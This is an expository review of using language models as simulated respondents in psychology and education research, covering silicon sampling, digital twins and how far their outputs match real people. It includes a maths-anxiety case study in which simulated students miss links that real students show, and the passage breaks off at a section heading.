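# Language Model Outputs as Substitutes for People in Psychological and Educational Research: Missed Distress, Validation and Supervision

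## How language models are made to answer as people

Researchers in psychology, education and the social sciences have begun to give their questionnaires and experiments to language models as well as to people. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. If a researcher describes a person to the model and asks for that person's answers, the model returns a full set that can be recorded in the same way as a human participant's. A model prompted in this way is a simulated respondent. Its answers become a psychological proxy when someone treats them as evidence of what real people feel, think or do.

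For *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025) at the University of Trento in Italy wrote a persona prompt, a short description of the person the model should answer as. The prompt was a paragraph in Italian with blanks for gender, age, year of study and economic circumstances, which a computer program filled at random. One version describes a 20-year-old woman in the second year of a psychology degree who grew up and still lives in middling economic circumstances. The paragraph ends by asking for answers that are "original, creative, and consistent with your unique characteristics". A maths anxiety questionnaire follows, with 23 situations such as taking a maths exam, working out a shopping bill and reading the word "algebra". The model rates each from 1 (not anxious at all) to 5 (very anxious), so its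 reply is 23 numbers. The team simulated 300 students with GPT-3.5 and another 300 with GPT-4o, both now old OpenAI models, and found that the simulated students only partly resembled real psychology students.

Early versions of the prompt produced incomplete replies, or the same reply to every question, and the team revised it until the output had more of the variety of human data. Such revision is ordinary, but it means that some of the simulated data's resemblance to human data comes from the researcher's own changes to the prompt.

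### From prompt to answer

The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, it computes the probability of each token that might come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. The reverse is true after "Can you eat". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A persona prompt affects the same calculation. Putting "psychology student, aged 20" before the question about the maths exam changes the probabilities of the numbers 1 to 5 after it.

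Two runs of one prompt can differ because the software usually draws the next token at random, favouring the likelier ones, instead of always taking the likeliest. Suppose the model gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and the software draws in exact proportion. Over many runs, about six replies in ten will be a 4. A researcher who can see the probabilities need not draw at all. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, read them off directly for questions with a fixed list of allowed answers. For a prompt s and allowed answers c₁ to cₖ, the share of answer i is

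pᵢ = p(cᵢ | s) / Z, where Z = p(c₁ | s) + … + p(cₖ | s).

Z is the probability that the model gives one of the allowed answers. Aher and colleagues recommend rewording a prompt until Z is close to 1 and only then running the experiment in bulk, so that researchers can't choose the wording that produces the result they want.

Repeated runs do not always vary, though. Most chat models are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further to follow requests, and this can make their output much less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which one such model gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call how the answers should be distributed, it gave the correct split, 70 to 30. Two hundred runs of that prompt provide about as much information as one. When runs do differ, the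 difference comes from random sampling, so it would be a mistake to treat them as two students with different histories.

The layout of the questionnaire also matters. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes the usual procedure as slow because the researcher asks one question at a time and resets the model after each. Each reset removes the earlier answers, so the model has only the persona to stay consistent with. In the fast procedure, one long prompt requests many respondents at once, and the model generates each respondent with the previous ones still in its context.

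### Four kinds of simulated respondent

A persona prompt gives the model a few facts about a type of person. Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person sentences about ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and stopped where the answer should start. Aher and colleagues used only a title and a surname. In their prompt, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the model fills in her judgment. Changing the name creates a different participant. Many people would fit either kind of description, and Argyle and colleagues stated that success with groups would not mean that a model can simulate a specific individual.

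A digital twin, in the strict sense, starts from one person's own data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer questioned each of them for about two hours on their life story and their views. The transcripts ran to some 6,500 words on average. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that participant's transcript into the prompt and had the model imitate him or her on questions whose real answers they had held back. (The paper first appeared in 2024; its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.)

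Twins no longer require much programming. Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, describe a website where a researcher uploads a survey, picks a sample of twins and gets a data file back in minutes. Each prompt has four parts:

- an instruction to answer as the twin of a human
- a description of the person
- the survey as plain text (a model can't drag a slider, so it receives the end labels and the permitted range)
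- the format for the reply

For the platform's main sample, the description can be a person's full record of 500 questions and answers, a one-paragraph summary, or only demographics. Using only demographics is equivalent to a persona prompt. The researcher can also leave the description blank to see how the model answers without information about a specific person.

Authors use the term "digital twin" loosely. Ciringione and colleagues apply it to simulated students whose profiles were random, and *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (2026), a follow-up with nearly a thousand human observations, applies it to students and experts simulated with GPT models.

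In a role-play, the model holds a conversation, usually to train the person it is talking to. Trainee psychotherapists learn most of their core skills while already treating patients, and *MyMentorLLM* (2026) objects that real patients should not bear the risks of early mistakes. One alternative is PATIENT-Ψ, a set of simulated clients described in *The Average Patient* (2026), a survey of the field. Its developers built the clients from the models of a patient's thinking used in cognitive behavioural therapy, and clinicians validated them. The survey also cites a randomised study of more than ninety novice counsellors in which simulated practice improved measured skill. Some developers instead generate counselling conversations in bulk to improve counselling chatbots, a purpose that *PSI-Bench* (2026) distinguishes from training people.

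Language models also play pupils in teacher training. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), 15 trainee teachers at an American public university practised on "Josh", a model playing a fifth-grader who has to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They had five sessions with Josh, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Some reported that he talked too much or was "too smart", and that this made it harder to draw out his thinking.

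A role-play can succeed as training and still be poor evidence about patients or pupils. According to *The Average Patient*, evaluations of simulated patients rely mainly on experts judging whether a transcript looks plausible, and the benchmarks do not compare simulated answers with real people's answers item by item.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a narrower body of data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on the result. They kept the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They counted only the model's errors on the tokens that recorded a human choice, so that it was trained to predict what participants did rather than the wording of the instructions.

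The most recent example from psychology is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) released in November 2026 in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Its 288,307 records come from questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and 78 social science experiments. The team trained Chiron to estimate people's traits from what they have written or answered, to predict answers withheld from their records, and to reproduce the spread of answers in an experiment. Experimenters rarely publish individual answers, so for the experiments the team generated virtual participants whose answers match the published averages, spreads and effects. Part of Chiron's data is therefore synthetic and linked to real people only through summary statistics.

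### Where the idea came from, and its appeal

Two of the founding papers appeared within weeks of each other. In one, first posted in August 2022, Aher and colleagues proposed the Turing Experiment, which tests whether a model can stand in for a whole sample of participants and reproduce a known finding. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a single human. Aher and colleagues tried to reproduce four classic findings, from the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects a share of some money; sentences that mislead the reader about their grammar; Stanley Milgram's electric-shock study of obedience; and the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people guess at a quantity. Recent models reproduced the first three. In the guessing task, most simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium, unlike human participants.

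Argyle and colleagues followed in September 2022 with "silicon sampling", a name that has stuck. Their starting point was that the people who write on the internet, and so supply a model's training text, are no cross-section of voters. If V is a vote and B a person's background, the overall vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

A model's own distribution of backgrounds, P(B), is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and generated one silicon subject for each participant. This corrects the mix of people in the sample but does not change P(V | B), how a person of a given background would vote. Researchers have to trust the model for P(V | B) until someone compares its output with human data.

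In July 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues brought the question to a broad audience of psychologists in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had tracked average human ratings very closely, though they called this "just one anecdote". They expected models to supplement people rather than replace them, by helping researchers try out early hypotheses, pilot questionnaire items and check results after collecting human data. They also warned that any one model can act as only a single participant. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are "in various ways indispensable". By 2025, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* listed uses across psychology, economics, sociology, marketing and consumer research.

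*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for substituting models for people, three of them commercial products, and counted the reasons given. Fourteen cited speed and scale, eight cited cost, eight cited the chance to add demographic diversity, and six cited the protection of participants from harm. One proposal put models at about thirty times cheaper than Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers hire people for small tasks, and Venkat and colleagues mention that a simulated respondent could eventually cost around one cent. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* (Sohail and Zhang, 2025) adds the time that ethical approval takes and the further requirements for studying vulnerable groups. In education, *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) points to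 the privacy and liability risks of letting trainees learn in real classrooms.

Protection from harm is the most serious of these motives and also the most awkward, because when a study is too dangerous to run on people, its simulated results are very hard to check against theirs. Aher and colleagues, for example, suggested simulating experiments on what to say to a suicidal person, which no ethics committee would lightly allow on people who are actually suicidal. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics called using simulated answers on such subjects "so incredibly risky", since wrong answers could affect treatment and policy. Hard-to-reach groups raise a milder form of the same problem, because the researchers who most need a simulation have the fewest human answers to test it against.

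### Scales, cut-offs, reliability and validity

Most of these studies use self-report scales, which are fixed lists of items on which people rate themselves. The researcher adds the ratings into a score. The maths anxiety scale has 23 items rated 1 to 5, so totals range from 23 to 115. On the PHQ-8, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often each of eight symptoms has troubled them in the past two weeks, from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 24. Nobody can observe anxiety or low mood directly, so the score depends on people noticing their own state and being willing to report it.

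A cut-off is the score at which a tester starts to treat someone as probably having the condition. For the PHQ-8 it is usually 10. A lower cut-off catches more people who are unwell but also raises more false alarms. Some studies instead split their sample at the median, the middle score, as Ciringione and colleagues did to form "high" and "low" anxiety groups. A median split puts about half of any sample in the "high" group, however calm its members are, so the label doesn't show who needs help.

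A scale is reliable if it gives much the same result when the same person takes it again and nothing important has changed. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same survey questions again after two weeks, the answers agreed only 79.5% of the time. That figure is a sensible benchmark for a digital twin, because we can't expect a twin to match a person's answers much more closely than the person does two weeks later.

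Validity is whether a score measures what the researcher takes it to measure, for the people and purpose at hand. A reliable score isn't necessarily valid. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms is perfectly consistent, and so is a model that gives the same answer 200 times. Validity also applies to a particular use of a questionnaire, not to the questionnaire itself. Earlier research had validated the Italian maths anxiety questionnaire on undergraduates by testing the link between people's anxiety and their own answers. That gives good reason to read a high score from an Italian undergraduate as a sign of anxiety, but no reason to read the same score from GPT-4o that way.

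## What simulated answers must match, and how well they do

Before anyone can read GPT-4o's anxiety score as a sign of human anxiety, they have to compare its answers with people's. Simulated answers can do well on one part of that comparison and badly on another, so it helps to separate six levels of match, each with its own test:

1. Plausibility: a reader can't tell a simulated answer from a person's.
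2. Averages: the simulated group has the same mean as the human group.
3. Effects: a treatment that lowers people's scores also lowers the simulated scores.
4. Spread: each possible answer is as common in the simulation as among people.
5. Individuals: the simulation of a particular person gives that person's answers.
6. Relations: variables that go together in people go together in the simulation, and equally strongly.

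Two data sets can have the same average but differ on every later measure in the list. In this invented example, six students rate their exam anxiety from 1 to 5, and three of them read a reassuring message first. A model then simulates the same six students, using persona prompts that include their hours of sleep.

| Student | Read the message | Hours of sleep | Human rating | Simulated rating |
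|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| B | no | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | no | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| D | yes | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| E | yes | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| F | yes | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each simulated rating is plausible for a student, and the human and simulated ratings both average 3. But the message lowers the human average from 4 to 2 and raises the simulated average from 2.7 to 3.3. The simulated ratings also range only from 2 to 4, while the human ratings range from 1 to 5. The model predicts no student's rating correctly. Students who slept longer are calmer in the human data but more anxious in the simulation.

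A simulation can match people at one level without matching them at the others. One that predicted every person's answers perfectly would pass all six, but Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals fairly well and still narrow the spread of answers and exaggerate the relations among them. Realistic-looking data also does not show that a simulated effect is right, a point that *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes in its title.

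Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria for it: readers can't tell the answers from human ones; readers can infer the persona's background from the answers; the answers follow naturally from the prompt; and the patterns linking ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in comparable human data. The first three are about how an answer reads, and a model could satisfy them with stereotypes, since a stereotyped answer makes the persona's background very easy to guess. Only the fourth is demanding, and they set no numerical threshold for it, asking instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

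### Plausible answers and accurate averages

Models passed the plausibility test early. Argyle and colleagues took four-word lists describing Democrats and Republicans that people had written for an earlier survey, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write similar lists. They hired 2,873 judges to guess whether each list came from a person or a computer. The judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to a human. GPT-3 could therefore write what a partisan might write, but the test didn't measure how many partisans would write it.

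*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is a recent example for averages and shares. It describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. On survey questions held out of its training, the model's error was 0.045 in total variation distance, meaning about 4.5% of the answers would have to move to a different option to match the real shares. That is 19% lower than the error from using the national figure, which was 0.056. The model also got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting an answer that did not move as half right. These results are respectable, but most of the apparent accuracy comes from groups within a country tending to answer alike.

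### Effects: right order, wrong size

The best evidence for substitution comes from experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample in each condition, then compared the conditions as they would with human participants. Across 476 treatment effects, the predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

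The work has since appeared in Nature as *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have memorised the results. In a second archive of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many interventions at once), the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled experts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that predictions in the earlier version were weaker for field experiments and for effects that differ by gender or ethnicity.

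The same simulations exaggerated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper, puts the simulated effects at about twice the size of the real ones. The correlation could still be 0.85 because it measures only whether larger predictions go with larger results, so multiplying every prediction by ten would not change it.

The Nature paper also combined the model's predictions with human forecasts, and Bickley reports that the combination was more accurate than either alone. This is what we would expect if people and models make partly different mistakes, because some of them would cancel out. The result is a good argument for adding a model to a panel of forecasters, but a much weaker one for using a model in place of human participants.

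Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the effects of a single factor) and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were two to three times as large as those in people. Where the original study had found no effect, the simulations produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time. If there were no real effect, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance.

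Some of those null results may be real effects that a human sample was too small to detect, and Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated data may simply contain less noise. Even so, a significant simulated result was about as likely when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one, so it gives a researcher almost no evidence of whether people would show the effect. The 81% figure alone makes the simulations look much more reliable than this, and it doesn't hold for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers validate simulations, cites a fall in the replication rate from 77% to 42% on such topics.

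Park and colleagues ran five experiments on their 1,052 participants and on simulations of them. Simulations prompted with only demographics inflated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding each person's interview and survey answers reduced that factor to 4.9. In one experiment, the human effect was 0.04 standard deviations and far from significant, but the demographic simulations produced a significant effect of 0.23. Simulations built from survey answers alone produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

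Part of the inflation is arithmetic. The usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is

d = (mean with treatment − mean without) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. If a treatment moves the average by half a point and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. If the simulated average moves by the same half point but the answers spread only 0.7 as widely, d rises to 0.71. That is an inflation of 1.4, so a factor of 4.9 or 8.2 would need either much narrower answers still or simulated respondents who react too strongly. The practical cost falls on the next human study. The sample that an experiment needs grows with 1/d², so a researcher who plans around an effect twice too large will recruit about a quarter of the people required.

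Newer models are better at predicting effect sizes, at least when researchers ask for them directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the forecast was the average effect in the other papers. For Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Astra, the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is ideal, which is far from a twofold exaggeration.

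But Vivalt's models forecast the result of each experiment as a whole, so there are no individual answers to examine. Each forecast was a number with an uncertainty range of about the right width. The result supports trusting models as forecasters, but it doesn't show that their simulations of people can be trusted. If anything, it makes simulated respondents less necessary, because a researcher who only wants the size of an effect can ask a model for it directly.

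### The spread of answers

Simulated respondents tend to resemble each other more than real people do. Hullman and colleagues list several studies that report this variance compression. Park and colleagues measured it on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. With only demographics in the prompt, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times that of the human answers. Using the interview and survey answers together raised this ratio to 0.87. The richer prompts also halved the error in the averages, from 0.31 to 0.16 human standard deviations.

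In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) show that an effect can disappear when simulated answers vary too little. They built digital twins of 2,058 Americans and gave them classic judgment experiments that the same people had taken. In one, participants see a high or low number and then estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's estimates drift towards the number they saw, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so their estimates showed almost no such drift. In a choice between lotteries, every twin took the safer option, while people's choices were divided. The twins reproduced six of the ten effects that the humans had shown in experiments where different people see different versions.

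In a game of repeated guesses, some of these twins failed to match people because they always chose the best strategy, which only about 30% of people did.

### What the 85% and 88% mean

The most quoted figures for digital twins measure how well a simulation reproduces a particular person's answers. In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues compared each simulated answer on the General Social Survey with the real person's. The simulations were right 68.85% of the time, and people repeated their own answers two weeks later 81.25% of the time, a ratio of 85%. Toubia and colleagues made the same comparison on 17 held-out tasks. Their twins scored 71.72% and people's second attempts scored 81.72%, a ratio of 88%.

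The division allows for people's own inconsistency, but it hides how well a method with no knowledge of the person would do. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 3 where the person answered 5 on a five-point scale still earns half a point. Random guessing then scores 59.17%, which is already 72% of the human retest figure. In the current version of Park and colleagues' study, always giving the commonest answer to each question scores 59.3%, or 75% of the retest figure. So these ratios effectively start at 72% or 75%, and a better measure subtracts the baseline first:

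share of the gap closed = (simulation − baseline) / (retest − baseline).

| Simulation | Baseline | Simulation's accuracy | People's retest | Ratio | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, demographics only | 59.3% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 76% | 5% |
| Park and colleagues, interview | 59.3% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 87% | 50% |
| Park and colleagues, interview and survey answers | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |
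| Toubia and colleagues, digital twins | 59.2% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88% | 56% |

The table slightly overstates how well Toubia and colleagues' twins perform because it compares them with random guessing. Always giving the best fixed answer does at least as well as guessing, so it would have been a stricter baseline. In the most striking row, the first, a persona prompt with only demographics, the kind most studies use, scores 76% but barely improves on always giving the most common answer. The two-hour interview adds a good deal more.

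The ratio also treats all errors alike. When people change their answers, the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out across a large group, whereas a simulation's errors can all go in the same direction. Toubia and colleagues asked participants whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. The first time, 45.1% of people refused, and the second time 44.8% did, but only 4.0% of the simulated twins refused.

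Results also vary by task. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where participants divided real money, no prompted simulation came closer to people's choices than the sample average did. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five distortions in twins' answers.

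*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates correlation across people from correlation within one person's set of answers. The first measures whether the twins of more anxious people give more anxious answers, and the second measures whether a twin rates the same items high and low as the person does. A twin could do well on the second measure just by rating an exam as more frightening than a shopping bill, as nearly everyone would, but that would not help identify the anxious people.

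Centaur, the model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments, has the strongest record of predicting choices in the laboratory. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, using the probability it gave to each choice a person made. Its average score (the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better) was 0.44, against 0.56 for cognitive models designed for each task and 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning. This means Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. It still predicted choices better than both when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a gambling task.

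Centaur's prediction of individuals' choices is a real achievement, but it saw each person's earlier choices in the same experiment before predicting the next. Binz and colleagues also had it play three tasks using its own previous choices. On one of them it reproduced the human mix of strategies, which is evidence that it can match the spread of people's behavior. Choosing between slot machines is different from reporting how one feels, however, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that Centaur's answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording changed the meaning.

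### Relations between variables

Simulated people also answer too consistently. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for simulations given only demographics, and 0.21 for those given interviews and survey answers. A single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation among people, but 43% and 24% in the two simulations. One answer from a simulated person therefore predicts the rest better than it would for a real person. If the same thing happened on an anxiety questionnaire, simulated students who feared exams would report the other fears on the list more often than real students who fear exams do.

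High accuracy doesn't protect against errors of this kind. Hullman and colleagues explain why with a simple regression, in which Z marks a group (1 for women and 0 for men, say) and β is the real difference between the groups' answers. If ε is the error in each simulated answer, the simulation gives

estimated difference = β + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z).

The last term disappears only if the errors are unrelated to the group. Suppose a simulation makes women 0.2 points too calm and men 0.2 points too anxious. In a sample that is half women, the average error is zero, but the estimated gap between women and men is off by 0.4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time, instead of 95%. Hullman and colleagues therefore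 want studies that set out to confirm a hypothesis to use calibration, which corrects the simulated estimate with a human sample.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tests whether a relation in human data carries over to simulated data by fitting the same regression to both and comparing the slopes. The relation transfers if the difference between the slopes is compatible with zero and the simulated slope is clearly different from zero in the same direction as the human slope. If the slopes clearly differ, the relation does not transfer. Any other result is indeterminate, so a simulation doesn't pass just because it is too small or noisy to reveal a difference.

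### What a claim about distress needs

How closely simulated answers must match real ones depends on the claim being made about distress. Accurate averages are enough to support the claim that students fear exams more than shopping bills. The claim that a breathing exercise lowers anxiety requires the simulated effect to have the right direction, and also the right size if a school will use it to decide whether the exercise is worth the time. Simulated answers that are only plausible or moving don't support either claim.

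To count distressed people correctly, simulated scores must match the spread of human scores, especially at the upper end. If scores on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, about 21% of people score above the usual cut-off of 10. If the average stays at 6 but the spread shrinks to 0.7 of its size, as it did in Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, the figure falls to about 13%. The simulation would then miss more than a third of the people above the cut-off, even though its average is correct. Real scores are lopsided, which makes the upper end matter even more. In Toubia and colleagues' human sample, the median score on an anxiety scale with a maximum of 63 was 7, and the highest was 59.

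To identify which people are distressed, or whom a screening test would miss, researchers need simulated answers that match those of individuals, specifically the distressed ones. If one person in ten is distressed, a simulation that classifies everyone as not distressed is right 90% of the time but misses every case. To explain distress, researchers need simulated answers that reproduce the relations between variables. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, for instance, depression scores correlated at −0.55 with having a clear sense of oneself. A simulation would have to reproduce a correlation of about that size before anyone used it to study the cause of distress.

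The published accuracy figures mostly concern political attitudes, economic choices and textbook experiments on judgment, so they do not show whether simulated answers meet these requirements. Toubia and colleagues asked their participants 21 questions about anxiety and 22 about depression, but they gave those answers to the participants' simulated "twins" as background and tested the twins on other questions.

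## Anxiety that simulated students fail to show

Obscured distress is real people's distress that simulated data leave out, put in the wrong place or describe without its causes. For example, a student may dread her statistics exam because the lecturer calls people up to the blackboard, and may sleep badly the week before. A simulation of students like her omits this distress if the simulated students feel fine about statistics. It detaches the distress from its cause if they dislike exams and report anxiety, but nothing ties the anxiety to the exams. It can also replace her everyday words with clinical ones, so that the simulated students talk about "panic" and "psychopathology" where she would mention the blackboard and the lost sleep.

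An average anxiety score can reveal only an omission, because the average may be right no matter what the simulated students connect their anxiety with. The other two errors still matter to a school, because it can't do much about anxiety in general but can change specific things, such as how a lecturer uses the blackboard. To find these errors, researchers need to record which ideas people associate with each other. Most of the evidence comes from the University of Trento team that simulated psychology students with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and mapped their word associations.

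### Building a map of associations

The team calls the map a forma mentis network, after the Latin for "mindset". They build one person's map in five steps:

1. The participant reads a cue word, such as "exam", and quickly writes the first three words that come to mind.
2. The participant does the same for the other cues. With 40 cues, that makes up to 120 associations.
3. The participant rates every cue and every association from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).
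4. Software links each cue to its associations, but doesn't link the associations to each other.
5. The software marks each word as positive, negative or neutral by comparing its rating with the participant's other ratings.

To make a group map, the researchers merge the members' links and pool their ratings. A word counts as negative if its ratings are lower than those of the group's other words under a fairly lenient statistical test, so the label is relative to the group's own ratings.

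Here is an invented student who answers three cues:

| Cue | Associations |
|---|---|
| anxiety | exam, fear, stress |
| exam | grade, fear, study |
| mathematics | numbers, anxiety, exam |

A word's degree is the number of different words it is linked to. "Anxiety" is linked to "exam", "fear", "stress" and "mathematics", so its degree is 4. The student can add at most three of these links when "anxiety" is the cue, and any others come from cues that made the student think of anxiety. The degree of "exam" is 5.

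Jaccard overlap measures how far two words share the same neighbours. If A and B are the sets of words linked to each, then

J = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in A or B or both).

"Anxiety" and "exam" have seven different neighbours between them and share two, "fear" and "mathematics", so J, the proportion they share, is 2/7, or about 0.29. J is 0 if two words share no neighbours and 1 if they share all of them.

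This student wrote "exam" straight after "anxiety", which is the plainest sign that exams worry her. But this direct link lowers the overlap, because it adds "exam" to one set of neighbours and "anxiety" to the other, and neither word is in both sets. Without the link, J would be 2/5, or 0.40. A low overlap therefore doesn't mean that nobody connected the two words.

### Too much anxiety in 2023, too little later

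The first study to give language models this exercise raised the opposite worry, that chatbots might pass on people's dislike of maths to the students who use them. In *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023) gave each model ten cue words without asking it to play a role, and requested three associations and ratings each time. They repeated this at least 159 times per cue to match an earlier study of 159 Italian high-school students.

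| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of "math" (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Negative share of its associations | 61% | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Different associations | 30 | 134 | 149 | 48 |

ChatGPT's share of negative associations was closest to the students', and GPT-3's was higher than theirs. GPT-4's associations were much more positive, although they still included "anxiety", "intimidating" and "struggle". Abramski and colleagues welcomed the shift as a sign that newer models might be less biased. That is reasonable if the model is a maths tutor, but a faithful simulation of students has to include negative associations, which made up 46% of the real students' total. Making a model more encouraging about maths may therefore make it a worse psychological proxy.

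### Maths anxiety and the word "anxiety"

In November 2025, Ciringione and colleagues moved from the mood of the associations to how a student's map relates to that student's maths anxiety. They compared their simulated students with two samples of psychology students. The simulated students and 70 of the psychology students answered the same 40 cues, while the other 57 psychology students answered a different set. All of them also filled in the maths anxiety questionnaire.

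The simulated students served as a control. If the relation had appeared in them too, the wording of the tasks might have produced it. If it appeared only in people, the team would attribute it to psychological mechanisms that machines lack.

The team tried to predict the questionnaire scores from three or four features of each map: the degree of "anxiety", the ratings of "anxiety" and "math", and in some cases the degree of "math". The table gives the share of the variance in scores that these features explained, from 0% if they didn't help predict the scores to 100% if they predicted them perfectly.

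| | Total score | Being tested | Everyday maths | Watching others do maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student sample (70) | 23.8% | 19.9% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Second student sample (57) | 34.7% | 40.5% | 27.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (300) | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o (300) | 7.2% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

In both human samples, the strongest predictor of maths anxiety was the degree of "anxiety", meaning the number of cues that made a student think of it. Students with a higher degree reported more maths anxiety. This isn't very surprising, but it held in a second sample with mostly different cues, and many findings of this kind haven't been replicated that way. The ratings of the two words added little to the prediction, and not consistently.

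Small samples inflate the share of variance explained. With 57 or 70 people, three or four features would explain about 5% or 6% of the variance by chance, compared with about 1% for 300 simulated students. That difference is far too small to account for the gap between people and GPT-3.5. The pattern in GPT-3.5's results was also different, as more anxious simulated students had slightly fewer links to "math" and the degree of "anxiety" had no predictive value.

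GPT-4o's more anxious simulated students did have more links to "anxiety" and rated "math" lower, as expected of people. For anxiety about watching others do maths, GPT-4o's figure of 15.4% is higher than the 13.1% in the second human sample. Ciringione and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the correspondence between anxiety and the map is absent in both models. They warned that using digital twins to screen students "could yield false negatives, obscuring genuine emotional distress".

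The study didn't measure any false negatives, since no simulated student represented a particular real one. On the questionnaire, the simulated students reported more maths anxiety than the real ones, within a narrower range. The warning is a reasonable inference about what might go wrong, but it depends on the relation really being missing.

### Is the relation missing, or only the variety?

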